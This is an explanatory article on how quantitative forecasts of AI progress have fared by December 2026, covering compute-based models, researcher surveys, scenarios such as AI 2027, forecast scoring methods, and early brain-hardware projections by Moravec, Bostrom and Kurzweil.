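# How early quantitative forecasts of AI progress have fared

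## What was forecast, and where AI stood in December 2026

Quantitative AI forecasting attempts to put dates or probabilities on what artificial intelligence will be able to do. A forecast may give the year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, or the number of years AI will need to go from doing a fifth of office work to doing all of it. A few people published numbers like these in the twentieth century, and researchers and forecasting groups have produced them regularly since the 2000s. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that some forecasting models were shaping expectations in industry and government. They also found that estimates from most methods had moved earlier over about five years, and that the field had few resolved predictions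 to check them against.

### Compute, algorithms and measured ability

Most modelling of AI progress since 2020 starts from computing power. Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers little by little as the model works through examples. Each arithmetic operation this takes, such as one multiplication, is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP used to train a model is its training compute. The totals are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so four orders of magnitude more compute means 10,000 times as much. According to Sarma and colleagues, the training compute of leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, which is one order of magnitude every 15 to 20 months.

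Better methods save compute. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute that a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, reckoned that the efficiency of AI software was doubling roughly once a year. Effective compute puts both kinds of gain into one figure: physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with the methods of 2025 may be worth ten with those of 2020. For the largest training run at any given time, the formula is:

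effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

If, in one year, algorithms become twice as efficient, a dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP, and the budget doubles, effective compute grows sixfold. The framework assumes that some amount of compute, however huge, would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs an entirely new kind of algorithm will reject effective compute as a measure of progress toward it.

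Compute is an input, so researchers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a set way. The language model GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional questions. By 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach. Once the leading models all score near the top, a benchmark is no longer useful for telling them apart.

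METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon, which in principle has no such ceiling. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. An AI with a two-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however fast it works.

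Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of valuable work to far exceeding people. It has no agreed start or end. Davidson measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* instead measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson expects that period to last less than a year and mostly leaves it aside.

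### The main families of forecast

The oldest approach compares machines with brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew on comparisons between computers and animal brains to estimate how much hardware would equal a human brain, then used hardware progress to predict when machines would catch up. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 2009 version of this forecast and a similar one from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*.

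Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, distrusted this sort of extrapolation because a trend can break when its circumstances change, and single storylines because people put too much confidence in whatever they can easily picture. In their web application, The Uncertain Future, users entered separate probability distributions for such matters as how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would continue, how much computation a model of the brain would need, and whether a nuclear war would intervene. The application then combined these answers, so the dates it produced depended on each user's beliefs.

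Some forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports responses from 352 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, 21% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that put similar questions to a much larger group.

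*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), known as Bio Anchors, returned to biological comparisons with a more elaborate method. It used biological quantities, such as the brain's computing power or the computation performed by evolution, to estimate how much training compute a transformative AI would need. Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford the training run by projecting algorithmic progress, hardware prices and willingness to spend. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model uses the same distribution for the compute requirement and adds a feedback loop in which AI automates part of the research that improves AI.

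Tournaments and panels gather forecasts on many narrower questions. Some participants are specialists and others are superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-term questions. Ezra Karger and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, where the two groups argued for months and still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a more recent survey that opened in April 2026.

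Scenarios forecast events as a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) described the future year by year. Kokotajlo had meant to continue to human-level AI and beyond but "chickened out", according to the announcement of *AI 2027*. In that later scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did continue that far, describing AI progress through 2027 with as many concrete numbers as they could. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) note in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that the scenario's takeoff, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, happens entirely within 2027.

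| Year | Forecast | Method | Target event | Headline date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, 2009 | Moravec | Hardware growth set against the brain | AI that rivals human intelligence | Well before 2050 |
| 2009 | Rayhawk and colleagues, The Uncertain Future | Separate probabilities in one model | Strong (human-level) AI | None; it depends on the user |
| 2016 | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | Survey of researchers | High-level machine intelligence; full automation of labour | 2061; about 2138 |
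| 2020 | Cotra, Bio Anchors | Compute requirement estimated from biology | Transformative AI becomes affordable to train | 2052 |
| 2021 | Kokotajlo, *What 2026 Looks Like* | Year-by-year scenario | Events up to 2026 | None for human-level AI |
| 2022 | Karger and colleagues | Tournament with debate | Many separate questions | No single date |
| 2023 | Davidson | Compute model with AI-assisted research | AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043, after a takeoff of about 3 years |
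| 2023 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Survey of researchers | High-level machine intelligence; full automation of labour | 2047; 2116 |
| 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027* | Scenario with dated numbers | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of experts and superforecasters | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 (experts); 2028 (superforecasters) |

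### Why the dates do not line up

The years in the last column range from 2027 to 2138. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

The surveys show this most clearly, because the same study can produce two very different dates. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey the two dates were 69 years apart, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues, in a paper drafted mostly by language models, say that full automation also requires economic deployment. They misread the questionnaire, which told respondents to "think feasibility,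 not adoption". The questions did differ in their lead-up. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made the obstacles more vivid, though the gap alone cannot prove it.

Even the term HLMI has had several definitions. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked its main sample about machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Both thresholds are lower than "every task". A forecaster who thinks the last few tasks will be the hardest could, without contradiction,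 give dates decades apart for these definitions.

Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effect, a change in the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a lay summary of Bio Anchors, focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. Such systems might transform the world even if people were still better at many other jobs. Conversely, law, cost or habit might keep a very capable system from changing much for years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

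Newer models forecast events inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, gives dates for an Automated Coder. This milestone arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company can reach that point while its engineers are still useful, so the bar is lower than it may seem. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher in roughly the same way, as the point when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Both milestones, like Davidson's forecast of 2043, concern only cognitive work, whereas HLMI covers every task, including physical ones.

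The dates also measure different things. The survey dates are the years by which the combined answers give a 50% chance. Cotra's 2052 is the median year in which training becomes affordable. *AI 2027* used its authors' single most likely year, which falls before the median when a distribution has a long tail of later dates. Kokotajlo's median for the start of an intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The authors kept 2027 partly because changing the story would have been annoying.

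### AI in December 2026

By December 2026 the strongest AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier METR had put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at that rate a five-hour horizon would grow to roughly sixteen hours within a year. Long tasks are hard to measure, however. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. AI had also solved famous open problems in mathematics. The Decoder reported in May 2026, for example, that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős. AI wrote most of the code at leading laboratories, though Decrypt reported in October that people at Google DeepMind still had to steer or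 contribute to about 88% of changes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

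Progress was less dramatic outside the laboratories. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. The wider economy had changed little, and that month the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

By December 2026, none of the final target events in the table had happened. Machines did not do every task better and more cheaply than people, and no transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had occurred. Even Lifland and colleagues, who shortened their forecasts sharply in November 2026, still put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The deadlines of a few old predictions had passed, including Peter Voss's from 2007, which AI Impacts lists as predicting human-level AI in less than ten years. Nearly all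 the other forecasts could be scored only on intermediate results, such as how fast compute grew, when AI passed a benchmark, or whether a scenario had the right figure for a particular year.

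## How to score a forecast before its final date arrives

A forecast that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047 may not be settled until 2047. There are several ways to score it earlier using intermediate results, but all of them can mislead.

### Scoring the questions that have resolved

The most direct test compares probabilities with outcomes, question by question. Let f be the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and let x be 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Two formulas are in common use:

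Brier score = (f − x)²

logarithmic score = −ln(f) if the event happened, −ln(1 − f) if it did not

Lower is better for both, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, answered three questions about the coming year.

| Question | Happened? | Ada's forecast | Ben's forecast | Ada's Brier / log score | Ben's Brier / log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
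| An AI passes a certain exam | Yes | 95% | 50% | 0.0025 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.69 |
| A training run costs over $10 billion | No | 5% | 50% | 0.0025 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.69 |
| An AI wins a certain contest | Yes | 5% | 30% | 0.9025 / 3.00 | 0.49 / 1.20 |
| Average | | | | 0.30 / 1.03 | 0.33 / 0.86 |

Ada does better on the Brier score and Ben does better on the logarithmic score, which penalizes Ada's one confident mistake much more heavily. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have beaten them both, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

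Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. If Ada believes p but states f, her expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Her choice of f affects only the first term, which is zero only when f equals p.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) applies the Brier and logarithmic scores to forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave nuclear war a lower probability than other participants did, and it did not happen, so the specialists had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, they would have had the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it heavily penalizes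 dismissing an event that then happens. However, the penalty is infinite if an event given a probability of zero occurs, so they had to replace every 0 with 0.01, which changed 65% of the answers.

The nuclear example also shows why one outcome cannot refute a probability. If the true risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the world would have had about a 28% chance of avoiding one for those 25 years. Likewise, a forecaster who gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 would get a bad score if it arrived in 2029, but the 5% might still have been a reasonable reading of the evidence.

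### Checking the inputs and running the model again

When a forecast comes from a model, anyone can compare the model's inputs with what happened. By 2026, for example, anyone could check each of the projections behind Cotra's date of 2052 against several years of new data. Sarma and colleagues consider compute trends a far more robust signal than any specific arrival date. They add that compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient, so a model can have every input right and still be wrong about what the compute will achieve.

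Checking a forecast's inputs can also reveal errors that cancel out in the final probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 estimating the chance that North Korea will be a nuclear power within ten years. One gives the state a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The other reverses the two numbers. Both get 18%, so both would have received the same score when North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. But one was badly wrong about the state's survival and the other about its weapons programme, so they would need to correct different assumptions before forecasting again.

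With the real inputs in hand, it is possible to rerun the old model and see whether its answer becomes plausible. Take an invented model from 2020 with a very simple rule:

years to arrival = orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose a model built in 2020 puts an event six orders of magnitude of effective compute away and assumes growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The forecast date is then 15 years later, in 2035. If effective compute actually grew by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, the corrected date is 2030, and the model may be sound even though its original date was too late. If it grew by 1.2, the corrected date is 2025, which has passed without the event, so something else in the model is wrong, most likely the estimate that six orders of magnitude were enough.

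Rerunning a model can therefore rule it out but does much less to confirm it, because many other requirements would also give a date still in the future. Someone could also cheat by correcting only the inputs that move the old date toward what experts now expect. The *AI 2027* team instead compared the pace of real events with the pace in their story.

### Simple rivals

A good score may just mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts heads with 50% confidence before each toss of a fair coin. The forecaster will be almost perfectly calibrated without having shown any skill. A score therefore needs a comparison, preferably with the score of a simple method on the same questions.

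Two common, simple methods are to forecast no change and to assume that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants in its 2022 tournament beat neither, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

Predicting no change is a weak baseline for something that grows as fast as training compute. Extending the trend is a much tougher test, but there are several ways to extend it. If a quantity rose from 25 to 100 last year, adding the same amount again gives 175, while multiplying by the same factor gives 400. For a fair comparison, the rule and the years of data it uses have to be chosen without looking at the outcome, because otherwise someone can always find a trend line that would have beaten the experts.

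### Using an outcome to choose between forecasters

An outcome can also shift trust from one forecaster or model to another. The rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (probability A gave the outcome ÷ probability B gave it)

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is a public example. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as 16%, it was twice Christiano's, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Without a gold medal, the same reader should have favoured Christiano by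 only about 1.1 to one (92 ÷ 84).

Christiano soon agreed that two to one was too strong as advice to readers. Both numbers came from a few hours of thought, and they tested intuitions about contest problems more than either person's broader view of AI. The ratio also doesn't show that both forecasts did badly in absolute terms. Their Brier scores were 0.71 and 0.85, far worse than a coin toss, because both people had thought a gold medal unlikely.

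The same arithmetic shows that a few years without human-level AI are weak evidence against a model unless it put a large share of its probability on those years. Suppose one model gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and another gave it 2%. If it does not arrive by then, the odds of the first model against the second are multiplied by 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92.

### Thirty questions that count as five

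Scoring forecasts over many questions averages out luck only if the questions are fairly independent, and questions about AI often are not. If language models improve faster than expected, they will probably do better than expected on mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave low probabilities to the progress that occurred on all four AI benchmarks that had resolved. All four errors could have come from a single mistake about how fast language models would improve.

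A standard formula in statistics gives the size of the problem. If n results have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as this many independent results:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 30 questions have a correlation of 0.17 with one another, they provide about as much evidence as five independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because at that correlation any number of them would provide less evidence than six independent ones.

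Even good studies can count the same event more than once. In Tetlock and colleagues' data on nuclear weapons, the 25-year forecasts include five cases of a country declaring itself a nuclear power, but only three countries did so. Pakistan and North Korea each appear twice because the researchers asked about them in both 1988 and 1997.

### Vague wording and later opinion

Somebody also has to decide whether what happened matches the forecast. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is hard to say whether a chess computer would count as a high-IQ machine. Other old forecasts were much easier to judge, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

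Elon Musk's best-known AI forecast has the same weakness as the one from 1964. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes Musk as expecting AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", which meant 2025. BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "within two years". Both deadlines had passed by December 2026, but Musk never said what "smarter" meant. One judge could call the forecast nearly right because AI has solved open mathematical problems, while another could call it plainly wrong because no model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's November trial. Both would be choosing a definition after seeing the results. The best protection is to write down the test in advance, or at least to name the judges, as some forecasting sites do.

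Comparing an old forecast with what experts believe now does not show whether it was accurate, because the experts' current dates are forecasts too and could be wrong. Cotra's 2052 looks late beside the much earlier dates in many forecasts published in 2026. But if human-level AI arrives in 2050, the people who moved from 2052 to 2030 will have moved away from the truth. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. They also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. To the extent that this is true, the methods are less independent than they seem.

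### Which forecasts people remember

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Over the following decade, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

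Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice about training. The advice has clearly turned out to be bad. But the number of radiologists is a poor test of the narrower prediction, because radiologists also consult with other doctors and perform procedures, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay only when a licensed physician does the final read.

Remarks like Hinton's and Musk's become famous because they are bold, so a list of famous AI predictions will make forecasters' dates look too early. One reason, according to AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, is that people tend to state beliefs they think others do not share. In what AI Impacts calls a rough comparison, it found that public statements gave earlier dates than surveys did, by less than a decade at the median. Survey dates may also be too early, because most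 surveys question AI researchers, and optimists are more likely to go into the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests this could shift the combined dates by decades.

Systematic panels, by contrast, can seem to underestimate the pace of AI progress, partly because of when their questions resolve. A question about the year of an AI milestone resolves early only if the milestone comes early. If a panel correctly gives each of ten milestones an even chance of happening within ten years, perhaps two will have happened after five. Someone who grades only those two will conclude that the panel was too slow, even though its probabilities were right. Grading all ten, using the probability the panel gave each milestone of happening by year five, avoids this bias. The bias could account for some of the surprise over the Olympiad gold medal, since the 2022 tournament asked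 for the year of that event. It cannot explain the misses on benchmark scores in a fixed year, where the forecasts were too low.

### How far short-term skill carries

If people who forecast well over one year also forecast well over twenty, we could use early scores to decide whose forecasts of human-level AI to trust. Muehlhauser looked for evidence on whether this is true in past forecasts of ten years or more and found very little. Most of the forecasts were vague or lacked probabilities, and few had a baseline.

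The best evidence came from Philip Tetlock's work on political forecasting, most of which covered much shorter periods. According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy review, ordinary forecasters in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project did roughly no better than chance at putting the right answer above 50% about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate 375 days before closing as they were at 125. This suggests that their skill fades slowly, but these results cover only about a year, far short of twenty years.

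Tetlock and colleagues' later study includes forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat other well-educated participants on their own subject, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, with 0.097 against 0.092. Participants who did well on the five-year questions also seemed to lose accuracy more slowly afterwards, so early success in a subject may help predict later success in the same subject. But the groups were tiny, with only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, attributes the high accuracy to easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

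AI has changed much faster than national borders, and there are no resolved forecasts of human-level AI to learn from. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of the coming century, so trusting only the most accurate participants would leave a reader with much the same range of opinion.

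## Projecting computer hardware up to the power of the brain

Forecasters who compare computers with the brain, as Moravec did, estimate the year when a computer as powerful as the brain will become affordable. Most also add some years for developing the software.

### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs could already do some of its work, such as detecting edges and movement, so he could compare the two directly. He estimated that the retina makes a million such detections per image, at ten images a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

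retina: 1 million detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

brain: 1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second

The multiplication by 100,000 is the least certain step. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and that choice alone raised the answer tenfold. His first estimate, in the 1970s, had been 10¹².

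Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded to 10¹⁷. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared several brain regions with programs that did similar work. These comparisons gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, but Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

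In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed how much computing power it would take to match the brain for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), consulting more than 30 experts. He used Moravec's and Bostrom's approaches and two others, one based on the brain's energy use and one on its internal communication. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The older figures look reasonable beside his, but partly because he used some of the same methods. Nobody has tested any of these estimates by building a machine that matches a brain.

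### From operations to dates

Bostrom's projection is the easiest to follow. It uses this formula:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(operations needed ÷ operations available now)

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings, which takes six years if computing power doubles every 12 months and nine if it doubles every 18. Reaching 10¹⁷ would take about 16 doublings, or 16 to 24 years. Bostrom's published dates, 2004 to 2008 for 10¹⁴ and 2015 to 2024 for 10¹⁷, are close to the dates these calculations give.

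Moravec thought supercomputers were too valuable to use for imitating people, because people were plentiful. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he projected for the 2020s. Kurzweil used the same price. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | What happened |
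|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower bound | 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2015–2024 | Reached in 2018 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | About half of this in 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | About 2020 | About 200 times short in 2022 |

The last two results are based on a graphics card, the RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched in 2022 for $1,599. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, not counting the price of the rest of the computer. With the less precise arithmetic that AI models use, the card also meets Moravec's target. Instructions, operations and FLOP are not quite the same, but the differences are small compared with the thousandfold range of brain estimates. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, checked a similar forecast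 from an earlier Kurzweil book against an Apple desktop and found that it fell short by a factor of about 1,000, though the desktop was expensive for the raw computing power it provided.

Kurzweil's main error was overestimating how fast hardware would improve. His 2005 chart projected that personal computers would go from 10⁹ calculations per second to 10¹⁶ by 2025, which requires a doubling about every ten months. He brought that date forward to 2020 partly because specialised chips, like those for video games, might provide up to a thousand times more computing power per dollar. AI developers did switch to graphics chips, but Epoch AI found that the computing power per dollar of such chips doubled only about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

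With the slower trend, an error in the brain estimate also shifts the forecast by more years. Kurzweil wrote that if he had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand, the Singularity, his name for a period of explosive technological change, would come only about eight years later. At one doubling every two and a half years, the delay would be 25 years.

### How much computing AI turned out to need

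A language model performs roughly two FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or short chunk of text, that it produces. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at 20 tokens a second it needs:

2 × 175 billion × 20 = 7 × 10¹² FLOP per second

This is less than a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain. A model producing 100 tokens a second would have to use five trillion parameters for every token to reach Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. The leading companies rarely publish their models' sizes, so it is hard to say how close the best models of 2026 come.

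Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second more than 600 years. The old forecasts projected when hardware would be able to run a mind and mostly left out the computation needed to produce one, which is why later ones such as Bio Anchors estimated training compute instead.

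Moravec predicted that large computers at a factory, perhaps supercomputers, would learn from big sets of examples, and that manufacturers would copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper robots. AI companies now do much the same with their models. If one training run can supply millions of copies, it can be worth far more than one imitation human, so there is no need to wait for a $1,000 machine, a conclusion Moravec came close to but did not draw.

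### The software came by another route

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI had progressed slowly because its researchers had weak computers. He wrote that AI programs ran on about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computers became much cheaper over those decades, but research budgets shrank just as fast. Once researchers had more computing power in the 1990s, machines began to read text and drive across the country. The later success of models trained with enormous amounts of computing power supports his view that hardware strongly affects how fast AI progresses.

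The record so far does not support the idea that human-level software follows soon after the hardware. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, when Bostrom added a postscript saying that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. In December 2026, more than 21 years later, machines still could not do every task a person can. Eight years had passed since supercomputers reached his upper bound for the brain's computing power in 2018.

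Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience. His "wild guess" was that by 2012 people would know enough about the brain's learning rules and basic structure to copy them. He was right to doubt CYC, a project in which people typed in facts and rules, and to favour networks that learn. But he doubted backpropagation, the standard way of training such networks, which traces an error back through the network and adjusts each connection. He thought it worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that, and he could not see where enough detailed feedback would come from. Developers later used backpropagation to train GPT-3 to predict the next token in ordinary text, so the text itself supplied the feedback.

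Kurzweil relied on neuroscience even more. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument, brain scans were doubling in resolution every year and models of the brain followed close behind the data, so the software would be ready by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never converted this progress into years or compared it with the hardware trend, so it was unclear whether the software would arrive on time.

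The most literal way to copy the brain is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole brain emulation*, argued that people could probably achieve this by extending existing technology, whereas AI might need new ideas. Their hardware dates depended on how much detail the simulation required, as AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports:

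| Level of detail | FLOP per second | Supercomputer | $1 million computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons sending signals | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemistry of the cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

A supercomputer reached 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022, three years later than predicted. Brain scanning was much further behind. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 100 billion in a human brain. A list of Kurzweil's dates in the German magazine Computerwoche included the prediction that computers would be able to simulate an entire human brain by 2025, but nobody had done it by December 2026.

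*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) combined uncertain estimates of computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is possible at all. AI has since advanced further than emulation without needing a map of any brain. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work.

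### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil made so many predictions for specific years that other people could grade them in bulk. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) split his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. Nine volunteers each judged at least ten statements, in a random order, and one of them judged all 172. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

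Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that a second group of volunteers gave harsher grades, with 30% true and 57% false, but their grading was not randomised.

Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019 and 34 volunteers. This time the volunteers rated predictions true or weakly true in only about a quarter of their judgements, and plainly false in about half. They unanimously rejected five predictions, all about virtual reality or similar technology, such as phone calls that routinely included 3D images. The prediction they rated highest was that an underclass would still exist.

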